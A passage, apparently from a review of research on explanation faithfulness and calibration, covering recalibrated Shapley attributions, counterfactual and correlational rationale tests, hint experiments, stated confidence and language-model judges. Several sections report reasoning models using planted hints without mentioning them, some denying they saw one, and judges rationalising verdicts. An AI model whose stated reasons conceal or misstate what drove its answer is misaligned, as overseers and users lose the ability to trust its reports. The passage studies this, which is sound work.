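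In an earlier version of the paper, Decker and colleagues also compared the explanations with human judgement. Recalibration raised the rank correlation between Shapley values and the regions that people considered important from 0.164 to 0.240 for DenseNet, and from 0.126 to 0.172 for the vision transformer. The share of positive attributions inside the box around the labelled object also rose slightly, from 36% to 38% for DenseNet. Decker and colleagues treat both measures as proxies for whether an explanation highlights informative features. However, the measures mainly concern plausibility, and an explanation can improve on both by hiding a classifier's reliance on the background.

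### Which function to explain

There is good evidence that ReCalX makes scores on altered inputs more accurate, but people can still disagree about whether explaining those scores explains the classifier.

Supporters of recalibration can point out that a classifier in use is never given a photograph with 60% of its pixels set to zero. It scores such inputs only because the explanation method creates them, so correcting those scores does not misrepresent what the classifier does in practice. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example in which a network correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but masking irrelevant parts of the scan changes the prediction to "healthy" although the tumour is still visible. An attribution computed from the masked scan's score would treat the irrelevant parts as evidence of a tumour.

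The opposing argument is that the network does respond to masking in that way, so an explanation should include that response. If a correction removes every response that looks unreasonable, an auditor will see a more sensible classifier than the one that made the decision. An overconfident classifier that reacts strongly to one word will appear to react mildly, and that strong reaction may be the fault the auditor was looking for.

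Decker and colleagues try to meet this objection by restricting ReCalX to corrections that preserve information. These corrections are reversible, so the corrected scores carry as much information about the true class as the original scores. In the earlier version, they argued that temperature scaling doesn't change the behaviour to be explained because it doesn't change the predicted class.

Neither condition is strong enough. For two classes, replacing every score p with 1 − p preserves all the information but reverses every decision. Keeping the predicted class fixed rules out that case, but a change of temperature can still reorder the Shapley values of a probability without changing the decision, as in the example of the three-word post. ReCalX preserves the ranking of the classes for each altered input, but not the score differences used to compute attributions.

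A similar disagreement arose earlier over Shapley values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of filling in missing features. The interventional way ignores correlations between missing and known features, so it credits only features the model uses. The observational way fills in values that are likely given the known features, so it can also credit features the model doesn't use, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example. The same happened with real health data, where body mass index got a substantial observational attribution even though it was not an input to the model.

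Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational rankings depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and, for each applicant, set the highest-ranked features to their average values one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, so it would be more useful to applicants who want a different decision. In a second experiment, they simulated patients' response to a drug from the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes, because the model had picked a few genes from each correlated group and ignored the others.

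How to connect a model to Shapley values is still disputed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it a source of controversy.

ReCalX belongs mostly on the data side of this distinction. It uses true labels to fit the temperatures, its ideal explanation divides up information about the true class, and features score well in its retraining experiment if they predict that class. A hospital that uses a classifier to learn which measurements are informative about a disease has good reason to recalibrate first. Someone who wants to know why the classifier flagged one patient should at least start by explaining its original scores.

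Sridhar and colleagues' own method, MCal, instead applies a linear correction to the logits of a masked input, fitted so that the corrected prediction matches the classifier's prediction for the unmasked input. It uses no true labels, so if the classifier is wrong about an input, MCal fits the correction to the wrong answer. This is closer to the model side, since the corrected scores estimate the classifier's output for the full input. They tested MCal on eight medical data sets of images, text and tables, and it often reduced the bias from masking at least as much as retraining the whole model did.

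They also report that MCal reduced this bias more than temperature scaling did, but the comparison is weak evidence for MCal. They measured the bias by how much masking changes the frequencies of the predicted classes, and temperature scaling cannot change a predicted class. It can correct overconfidence on a masked scan, but that is a separate problem from masking changing the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy".

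Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier, and they intend the corrected version to replace the original in use. Chen and colleagues' gene experiment offers a precedent, in which they trained a model that spread its weight over correlated genes. Interventional attributions then reflected the data better while still describing the model accurately. Similarly, a platform that recalibrates its classifier with a single temperature can show moderators the recalibrated score and explain that score, so that the deployed function is also the one explained.

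ReCalX does not allow this because real posts contain all their words, so a platform can deploy only the temperature for the lowest perturbation level. The other nine are used only to compute the explanation. In the two-word example, an ignored feature received a tenth of the credit. A US lender that took its reasons for refusing a loan from such attributions could therefore break the rule against naming factors that its system did not score.

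## Tests of written rationales by changing the input

An auditor can test a highlight by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the score changes, but a written rationale may use words that don't appear in the input. If a classifier flags the harassment post and gives the reason "The author belittles another user", the post may not contain any of those words. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues therefore designed two tests that change the input in other ways, described in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023).

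One test, similar to sufficiency, turns the rationale into a new input and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In an example from e-SNLI, the first sentence describes people talking outside a building, and the second describes them having a chat before going in to work. The model predicted "neutral", meaning that the second sentence may or may not be true, and generated the rationale "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." A program then extracted "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" and gave them to the model as a new pair. The model predicted that the first implies the second, which contradicts its rationale.

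The program relied on standard phrasings and could build such pairs from only 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI rationales, depending on the model. The prediction changed for 17% to 24% of the rebuilt pairs. These failures are not conclusive, because a rebuilt pair, like a text with deleted words, lacks the context of the original.

### The counterfactual test

Atanasova and colleagues' other test, the counterfactual test, has been more influential. It has four steps:

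1. Run the model on an input and record its prediction.
2. Insert a word into the input, such as a random adjective before a noun, and run the model again.
3. If the predicted class is the same as before, discard the case.
4. If the class has changed, check whether the new rationale contains the inserted word. If it doesn't, count the rationale as unfaithful.

In one case, the first sentence described a man in a black suit and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral". When the tester changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", but its rationale was about height, not colour: "A man is not a tall person."

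Atanasova and colleagues trained T5-base, a small language model, to give predictions and rationales on three data sets. They inserted random words and words chosen by a second network trained to change the prediction into the inputs. In the worst case for each data set, they found an unexplained change for 37% of the examples in e-SNLI, 52% in ComVE (identifying which of two sentences violates common sense) and 59% in CoS-E (multiple-choice common-sense questions).

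These percentages do not estimate how often rationales are unfaithful. An example counts as a failure if any one of many insertions produces an unexplained change, so a longer search would find more failures. An accurate rationale can also fail the test, because the inserted word may make the model rely on a different part of the input, and the rationale may name that part instead of the word. Atanasova and colleagues assumed that this is rare and did not check it.

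The test remains in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies the version with random adjectives.

### The correlational counterfactual test

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, identified two faults in the counterfactual test. A model can pass it every time by repeating the whole input as its rationale, because the input contains the inserted word. The test also counts a word as important only if it changes the predicted class, so a word that moves a class's probability from 49% to 51% counts, but one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

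Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) measures the effect of an insertion by the shift in the whole predicted distribution,

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where P and Q are the probabilities before and after the insertion and the sum runs over the classes. This quantity is called the total variation distance. For two classes, it is simply the change in the probability of either class. The CCT is the correlation between this distance and whether the rationale contains the inserted word:

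CCT = √(m(1 − m)) × (average TVD with a mention − average TVD without) / (standard deviation of TVD),

where m is the share of rationales that contain the inserted word. A value of 0 means that words with large effects appear in rationales no more often than words with small effects. Repeating the whole input no longer helps, because the rationale would then contain the unimportant words too.

In one example, the text describes a carriage pulled by four horses, and the model must decide whether the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted the distribution by 0.7 towards "contradiction", and the model explained that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. The reasoning is poor, since a joyous horse can be thin, but the rationale includes the word that changed the score.

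Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Each prompt contained 20 solved examples with rationales written by people. For every test item, they tried inserting 20 random words in each of four positions and kept the 20% of insertions that another model judged most natural. The table shows the results when the model predicted before explaining. "Unexplained" is the share of changed predictions whose rationale did not contain the inserted word. ECQA is a set of common-sense questions with five possible answers.

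| Model | e-SNLI, unexplained | e-SNLI, CCT | ECQA, unexplained | ECQA, CCT | ComVE, unexplained | ComVE, CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 0.245 | 30.4% | 0.047 | 81.3% | 0.040 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.4% | 0.227 | 28.6% | 0.055 | 82.0% | 0.036 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.3% | 0.411 | 24.1% | 0.083 | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA rationales were the most faithful by the older test, but their CCT was close to zero because they were long and repeated much of the question whether or not the inserted word had mattered. The models tested are now obsolete and were imitating human rationales from the prompt, so the results are better evidence about the two tests than about current models.

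### Recalibration and the measured correlation

The CCT uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, so its results depend on how well they are calibrated. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 enlarges the shift in probability when a two-class logit falls from 4 to 3, but shrinks it when the logit falls from 1 to 0.5. Recalibration can therefore change which of two words appears to have the larger effect.

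The next table shows four insertions. The model predicts first and explains afterwards, and the tester applies the temperature only to the class scores, so the temperature doesn't change the predictions or the rationales.

| Logit before and after | Inserted word in rationale? | Shift, T = 1 | Shift, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | yes | 0.029 | 0.063 |
| 1 to 0.5 | no | 0.109 | 0.060 |
| 2 to −1 | yes | 0.612 | 0.354 |
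| 0.5 to −0.5 | no | 0.245 | 0.124 |

The CCT is 0.32 at T = 1 and 0.48 at T = 2. A reader who saw only these two figures might conclude that recalibration had made the rationales more faithful, although the rationales were the same at both temperatures. Recalibration can also lower the CCT. If the rationales had contained the other two words instead, it would have fallen from −0.32 to −0.48.

Measuring the shifts in log-odds would remove this dependence for two classes, because changing the temperature divides every shift by the same number, which does not affect a correlation. The correlation in the example would be 0.65 at any temperature. But log-odds give great weight to changes between tiny probabilities, such as from 0.0001 to 0.001, which rarely affect a decision. Siegel and colleagues chose total variation distance partly because it gives such changes little weight.

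Two models can score differently on the correlational counterfactual test (CCT) because one gives more extreme scores than the other. A tester can reduce this problem by first recalibrating both models on the same labelled data, or by reporting the CCT at several temperatures.

### The phi-CCT

In a follow-up on 75 models, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, dropped the probabilities again. Their phi-CCT is the correlation between two yes/no facts: whether the insertion changed the predicted class, and whether the rationale contains the inserted word. Let q be the share of insertions that change the prediction. Let h be the share of those words that appear in the rationale, and f the share of the other inserted words that do. Then

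phi-CCT = (h − f) × √(q(1 − q) / (m(1 − m))),

where m = qh + (1 − q)f is again the overall share of rationales with a mention. The counterfactual test measures only h. In the table of four insertions, h and f are both one half, so the phi-CCT is 0 at every temperature.

Siegel and colleagues also formally defined their complaint about the older test. They call a measure α-gameable if a model can get the value α with no statistical relation between a word's effect and its appearance in the rationale. The counterfactual test is 1-gameable because a model that repeats its input as its rationale gets a perfect result. They proved that the CCT and the phi-CCT are at most 0-gameable.

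The models came from 13 families and had between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. Siegel and colleagues evaluated 20,000 insertions on each of three data sets. Across all combinations of model, data set and prompt, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the counterfactual test accounted for 9%.

They found that both correlational measures give higher scores to short rationales, because random insertions rarely change a prediction. For one 72-billion-parameter model on ComVE, only 1.4% did. A concise version of a model might mention 40% of the inserted words that change the prediction and 5% of those that don't, while a detailed version mentions 90% and 30%. If 1.4% of insertions change the prediction, the concise version has the higher phi-CCT, 0.18 against 0.15. If half of them did, the detailed version would have the higher score, 0.61 against 0.42. The ranking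 therefore depends on how often the tester's insertions change the prediction, which is not a property of the rationales.

To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues asked each instruction-tuned model for rationales of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plotted h against f for each length. Their third measure, F-AUROC, is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It is 0.5 for rationales that carry no information about which words mattered and 1 for perfect ones, regardless of q.

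Within each family, larger models had a higher F-AUROC, and all the measures rose with accuracy on the task. This is encouraging, but the tasks required only common sense, and on such tasks the reason that sounds right is usually the one an accurate model uses. Siegel and colleagues note that the result may not hold when a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

Because the phi-CCT ignores probabilities, testers can apply it to commercial models that don't provide them, and temperature scaling can't affect it when the model predicts before it explains. But it also brings back the all-or-nothing treatment of effects that the CCT was meant to correct. If a platform removes posts that score above 0.9 for harassment, a word that raises a post's score from 0.60 to 0.92 gets the post removed. The phi-CCT would record no effect, because "harassment" was the more probable class both times. A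 tester could fix this case by using the platform's threshold to define the decision, but the test would still miss smaller shifts that don't cross it.

The loss could still matter despite the 92% figure, which describes averages over thousands of insertions and is weak evidence about any single rationale. The figure also depends on the scores. Most insertions barely moved them, and intermediate shifts were especially rare when the model wrote its rationale first, because its predictions were then more confident. With less extreme scores, more insertions would have intermediate effects, and the two measures would probably agree less.

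### Hints

Hint experiments apply the counterfactual test to longer written reasoning. The tester adds a cue, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A, to a multiple-choice question and keeps the cases where the model switches to that answer. The mention rate is the share of those cases where the model's reasoning mentions the cue.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that such cues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Later work focused on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mentioned cues more often than seven ordinary language models, which rarely did. The rates were still low. Young cites 2025 results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues 25%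 of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that used a hint but denied seeing one.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions, and got mention rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers, which are often all that a user sees. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the rates are imprecise.

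Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, applied a stricter criterion to 15 models. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, since a model can mention a preference and then follow it without saying so. All 15 models met this criterion less often when the preference came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. The rates differed by 0.08 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rate also fell when models had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary.

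Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale can omit a hint because it is incomplete, without misreporting anything. They sampled many answers to the same question and counted how often at least one acknowledged the hint. For one model and a professor's hint, at least one of 16 samples did so for close to 90% of questions. But a user normally reads only one sample, and if every sample had the same independent chance of mentioning the hint, a chance of only 13% would be enough to produce that result. When the hint was hidden in metadata, extra samples hardly raised the rate.

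Their other argument is stronger. They replaced the written reasoning with three dots when it had not mentioned the hint. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it left out the hint.

A mention rate has the same flaw as the original counterfactual test, because a model that always claimed to have used the hint would score 100%. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) corrects this by counting both omissions and false attributions, in which a model names information that did not influence its answer.

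Good results with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary use. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a method that gained 35 percentage points in the hint setting but 2 on more general questions. They instead looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. One model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. Attributing the error to the parameter names is useful because it lets a reader predict this change.

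### Unfaithful reasoning and uncertainty

The tests so far compare a rationale with the effect of a planted word or cue. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured dependence inside the written reasoning itself. For each step, they identified the earlier steps that it needs as logical support. They then measured how much the model's probabilities also depended on the remaining steps. For the final answer Y, the unfaithful part is

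I(Y; other steps | question, supporting steps),

which is the information that the other steps provide about the answer once the question and the supporting steps are known. If it is large, the answer depends on material that the text does not present as a reason for it.

On mathematical problems and multi-step questions, this kind of unfaithfulness was consistently higher when the model was less certain of its answer, but it was not consistently related to whether the answer was right. A low score might therefore be a reason to doubt the rationale as well as the decision. But part of this association may come from how unfaithfulness is measured. Information about an answer can't exceed the remaining uncertainty about it, so when an answer is nearly certain, the measured unfaithfulness must be small. An overconfident model could therefore appear more faithful than it would after recalibration.

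### Self-consistency checks

A model can also give its explanation in a form that a tester can check by running the model again. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models to edit the text so that their own prediction would change, list the words they couldn't decide without, or black out those words themselves. They then gave the altered text to the model in a new session, so that the earlier request couldn't influence the answer. The explanation passes the check if the prediction changes as requested, or if the model answers "unknown" once the important words are gone.

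In one hiring example, Llama 2 rejected a candidate for a software job. When asked for a small edit to the résumé that would change its answer, it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science, and it accepted the edited résumé in a new session. Across four data sets, whether explanations passed such tests depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. With the largest Llama 2, edits passed only for film reviews, and lists of important words passed only for two other tasks.

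Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten more recent models with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters. With each doubling in size, the share of edits that changed the model's own prediction rose by 12 percentage points. They also tried a prompt that made the model name the key words before editing them. The edits became smaller and closer to the words that people had highlighted, so the prompt would look better if judged by plausibility, but the edits changed the prediction less often.

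A model's explanations may also contradict each other. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) concerns models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. When the models rated the importance of whole fields and then of single words, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was often close to zero.

### Prompted words and attributions

Asking a model which words mattered to its decision takes much less compute than calculating an attribution, which may require thousands of queries. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods by masking the words each one chose and counting how often the predicted label changed. Madsen and colleagues had discarded every wrongly classified example. Otherwise, if a model labeled a positive review negative and the tester then asked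 for an edit to make it negative, the unchanged review would seem to pass. Fayyaz and colleagues kept the wrongly classified examples, which matters to an auditor who wants to know why a classifier made a mistake.

Fayyaz and colleagues' first results could not be used to judge faithfulness. On e-SNLI, several models answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the examples. Masking the entire input changed none of the predictions of Mistral-7B or Llama-2-7B, so even a faithful explanation could not have passed the test. They then fine-tuned the models on the task, which made them more accurate and less biased towards one label. The table shows the share of e-SNLI predictions that masking changed after fine-tuning.

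| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the model named | 16.3% | 33.0% | 22.3% |
| Words with the largest gradients | 50.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| Random words | 27.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Words people highlighted | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| All words | 68.7% | 57.3% | 81.3% |

On one of the three data sets, the words the model named mattered less than random ones for two of the three models. This is partly because models sometimes failed to follow instructions and named too few words or words that weren't in the text, so the tester masked less. On the other two data sets, which were about checking claims and medical occupations, the named words mattered more than random ones. The best attribution method picked words that mattered more than the named ones in all nine combinations of model and data set, although some other attribution methods did not.

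Temperature scaling doesn't affect a test that counts changed labels, but such a test misses any effect too small to change the label. Measuring the drop in log-odds could have shown whether the biased models responded to the masked words at all. The models were also small by current standards, and Kalyvas and colleagues' results suggest that larger ones would name better words.

### What a passed test leaves open

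*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that many of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests compare a model's rationale with its answer, and both are outputs. Different processes can produce the same consistent outputs, so the tests don't show which process the model used.

A person who had never seen a particular sentiment classifier could guess that replacing "boring" with "thrilling" in a film review would change its prediction. A language model could do the same from its general knowledge of reviews, without access to how it had classified this one. Madsen and colleagues accept such an edit as a faithful explanation if it matches the model's behaviour. On a stricter view, the edit shows one way to change the decision, but not necessarily what produced it. If the account name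 and the two insults together got a post flagged, replacing the insults with compliments might reverse the decision without revealing the role of the account name.

Tests based on mentions have a similar gap because they check only whether the rationale contains the inserted word. The rationale "The suit is blue, so the man is tall" would pass if inserting "blue" had changed the prediction, however the model used the word. The inserted words are also usually single adjectives or adverbs, so a model's rationales could be accurate about them and still omit its reliance on a name or a dialect.

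Tests that all measure faithfulness should agree with one another. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) applied two measures to the same rationales, and the measures disagreed on about half of them. One measure averages three checks, such as whether the model can answer questions from its own rationale. The other is Madsen and colleagues' check, adapted to free text. The amount of disagreement depends partly on a cutoff, because Dhaini and colleagues labelled only the top quarter of rationales on the first measure as faithful. But with this cutoff, two unrelated measures would also disagree half the time if the second passed half of the rationales.

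Their main aim was to compare rationales from different sources as examples in a prompt. They gave four models six solved problems with rationales written by people, by the model itself or by another model, and measured accuracy on new problems.

| Rationales in the prompt | ECQA accuracy | e-SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Written by the model itself | 0.753 | 0.711 |
| Written by people | 0.773 | 0.726 |
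| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 0.799 | 0.701 |

Choosing the model's own rationales by faithfulness hardly helped. Across six benchmarks, the most faithful rationales raised accuracy by about 0.01 compared with a random choice, on either measure. The least faithful lowered it by 0.035 on one measure and 0.041 on the adapted check, but the drop on the adapted check came entirely from a set of mathematical problems. On the other five benchmarks, the rationales that did worst on that check raised accuracy by an average of 0.028, more than those that did best.

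That result is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it appears, because the solved problems were ones the model had originally got wrong. Dhaini and colleagues had the model write new rationales for the correct answers, so the rationales justified decisions it had not made. They could help as worked examples without faithfully explaining the model's decisions.

Passing a test is even weaker evidence if developers train models to pass it. A model rewarded on the original counterfactual test could learn to repeat its input. The correlational measures prevent this, but Siegel and colleagues (2025) warn that a model could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, the kinds of words that testers insert. If developers also reward rationales that people approve of, the model might learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would reject its real reason.

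## Studies of language models that give a score, a confidence and a reason

A language model can give a moderator three conflicting signals of how certain it is. Suppose it has to decide whether a flagged post is harassment. It answers "yes" with a computed probability of 0.95, but when asked how sure it is, it writes "80%". Its written rationale begins "This might be friendly teasing, but", which most readers would take as a sign of serious doubt.

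The computed probability comes from the logits at the point where the model writes its answer. The stated confidence is generated text, which the model could have written differently, and the certainty implied by the wording has no numerical value until someone assigns one. Recalibrating one of these leaves the others unchanged. If the computed probability is 0.95 and the model writes "80%", fitting a temperature to the 0.95 does not change the "80%".

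Computed probabilities are also harder to get from a language model than from an ordinary classifier. Many commercial models don't provide them. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of the answer depends on that reasoning, and may be close to 1 even if another run would produce a different answer. Researchers therefore often sample several answers and use the share that agree as the score.

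### Stated confidence and decisions

If a model's stated confidence reflects what guides its behaviour, the model should decline to answer when its confidence is too low for the stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this on ten models from 2025, all since superseded. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, a penalty of λ points for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With confidence c, the expected number of points from answering is

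c − (1 − c)λ,

which is positive only if c is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.50 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. A model that states 80% confidence should therefore answer when the penalty is 1 and abstain when it is 10.

As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence hardly changed, which is correct because the stakes don't affect whether an answer is right. But the models also kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, their decisions about whether to answer matched their stated confidence in only 12% to 62% of cases when the penalty was 10 or more. GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% and acted consistently with its stated confidence 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

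Wang and colleagues then replaced each model's decision with the one its stated confidence implied. On a scale that divides the points by 1 + λ, GPT-5-mini's average on the same questions rose from −0.537 to −0.087, and the other nine models also improved. They conclude that stated confidence contains useful information that the models don't act on. This result only weakly supports that conclusion, because all ten models still averaged below 0, the score for never answering. The evidence is stronger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the same replacement raised GPT-5-nano's average over all penalties from 0.156 to 0.264.

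Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can fail this test even if its decisions follow another internal signal, such as its computed probability. Either way, a platform that wants its classifier to abstain when unsure should apply the threshold in its own software instead of leaving the decision to the model. It would first have to recalibrate the stated confidence, since the ECE on Humanity's Last Exam was between 0.47 and 0.85.

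### Components that write high confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked inside two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the cause of their inflated stated confidence. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced only that answer in the conversation with the correct one. They then measured the change in the model's preference for high ratings, defined as the average logit of six high ratings, such as 90, minus that of six low ones, such as 10.

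The researchers focused on cases where the correct answer sharply lowered the model's confidence, and traced which parts of the network were responsible. Most were feed-forward blocks in the middle and later layers; these blocks process each word position separately. The parts were largely the same for all three sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

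A control experiment on Qwen2.5-3B used four kinds of replacement answer. For one question, about Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had wrongly answered "architect". The table shows the average change over all the questions.

| Replacement answer | Example | Change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "politician" | −8.50 |
| Correct, in other words | "political leader" | −8.24 |
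| Wrong but plausible | "priest" | −7.71 |
| Unrelated | "board game" | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's answer with a correct one lowered its confidence about as much as replacing it with an absurd one. Confidence fell because the answer was no longer the model's own. The same components were largely responsible each time, so they appear to produce high confidence in whatever the model has answered, right or wrong.

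The analysis selected cases where the correct answer lowered the models' confidence, so it doesn't show that they were entirely insensitive to the truth. In other cases the correct answer raised confidence, and tracing those cases led to a different set of components, with no overlap in the top ten. The finding therefore explains one source of overconfidence in small models, though a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen had similar components.

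Zhao and colleagues also reduced the overconfidence by adjusting the output of ten components while the model rated itself. On one set of questions, this lowered Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.020. Platt scaling, which needs no access to the network's internals, lowered it to 0.008. A slightly weaker adjustment of the components had a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161, where lower is better), so the stronger adjustment was not clearly better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and it also penalises confidence that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. The stronger adjustment probably improved calibration partly by making the ratings less informative.

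### Certainty in the wording

Readers of a written rationale also judge certainty from phrases such as "clearly" or "it might be". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared such wording with internal confidence at each step s of a model's reasoning:

F(s) = 1 − |D(s) − C(s)|.

D is how decisive the step sounds, from 0 to 1, as rated by another language model that had seen examples of how people interpret hedged phrases. C is the model's internal confidence. If D is 0.9 and C is 0.6, F is 0.7.

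There is no agreed way to measure a model's confidence in a reasoning step, so the study used three measures. The first combines the model's hidden states with its token probabilities, the second uses token probabilities alone, and the third resamples the step ten times and counts how often the result agrees with the original. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, these gave average confidences of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70, respectively. Across all models and tasks, the rank correlations between confidence in a step and how confidently it was worded were 0.21, 0.45 and 0.16. How faithfully a model appears to express its doubts therefore depends a good deal on which measure is used.

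F also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The raw measure based on token probabilities can exceed 1, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. A raw value of 5.6 becomes a confidence of 0.70, which gives an F of 1 if decisiveness is also 0.70. Dividing by 10 instead would give a confidence of 0.56 and an F of 0.86 for the same text and model. A rank correlation mostly avoids this problem.

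F can be high even when the wording is a poor guide to the truth. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered only 6.3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam correctly, but its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.68. Its internal confidence was also unjustifiably high, so the wording matched it fairly well, and overall faithfulness was still between 0.65 and 0.79, depending on the measure of confidence.

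### Rationalisation in language-model judges

Developers often use language models as judges that compare two texts, pick the better one and explain why. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether irrelevant labels change these verdicts and explanations. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,000 comparisons of two summaries. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have won. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one found no clear winner in 94 and the other in 92.

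The judges saw each pair under five conditions:

- **Blind:** the summaries had no labels.
- **Truth:** the first summary's label attributed it to a language model and the second's to an older summarisation program. In the paraphrased pairs, the second label was in fact false.
- **Flip:** the two labels were the other way round.
- **Placebo:** the labels looked credible but carried no information.
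- **Reveal-After:** the judge gave a verdict with the flipped labels, then saw the original ones and could revise it.

The table shows how often candidate 1 won out of 1,000 comparisons with an ordinary prompt. The prompt allowed a tie, but the judges never declared one.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
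| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding the original labels raised candidate 1's share of wins by 29 to 49 percentage points. When the labels were flipped, candidate 1 still won at least 75% of the time, although candidate 2 should have won if the judges had simply preferred summaries attributed to a language model. The paper's main text describes this as almost no influence from the misleading labels, while its appendix describes it as strong influence. The counts show that adding labels changed the verdicts, but not that the judges based their verdicts on the labels' content.

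In the Reveal-After condition, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. The correction itself may have caused these changes, so they are not clear evidence that labels drive verdicts. Mistral-7B chose candidate 1 every time under both the original and the flipped labels, yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when one set of labels replaced the other.

The evidence about the explanations is weaker. For cases where the verdict was the same with and without flipped labels, Tapwal and colleagues measured how much the explanation changed by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. They report changes of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, two unrelated texts would get about 0.5, so it is hard to see how two explanations of the same verdict could differ by more. They also measured the share of explanations that were closer in meaning to a description of the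 favoured label than to one of the other label. The highest share was about 0.43, for Mistral-7B, and three of the five judges were at or below 0.10, so more explanations were closer to the other label.

A test of tone gives better evidence of rationalisation. Tapwal and colleagues expected judges to reward certainty and then describe it as precision. When they rewrote one summary to sound more confident without changing its facts, its share of wins rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 48% to 67% of the explanations contained language that matched the change in tone. A confident tone can therefore mislead a model assessing a rationale, as well as a person reading one.

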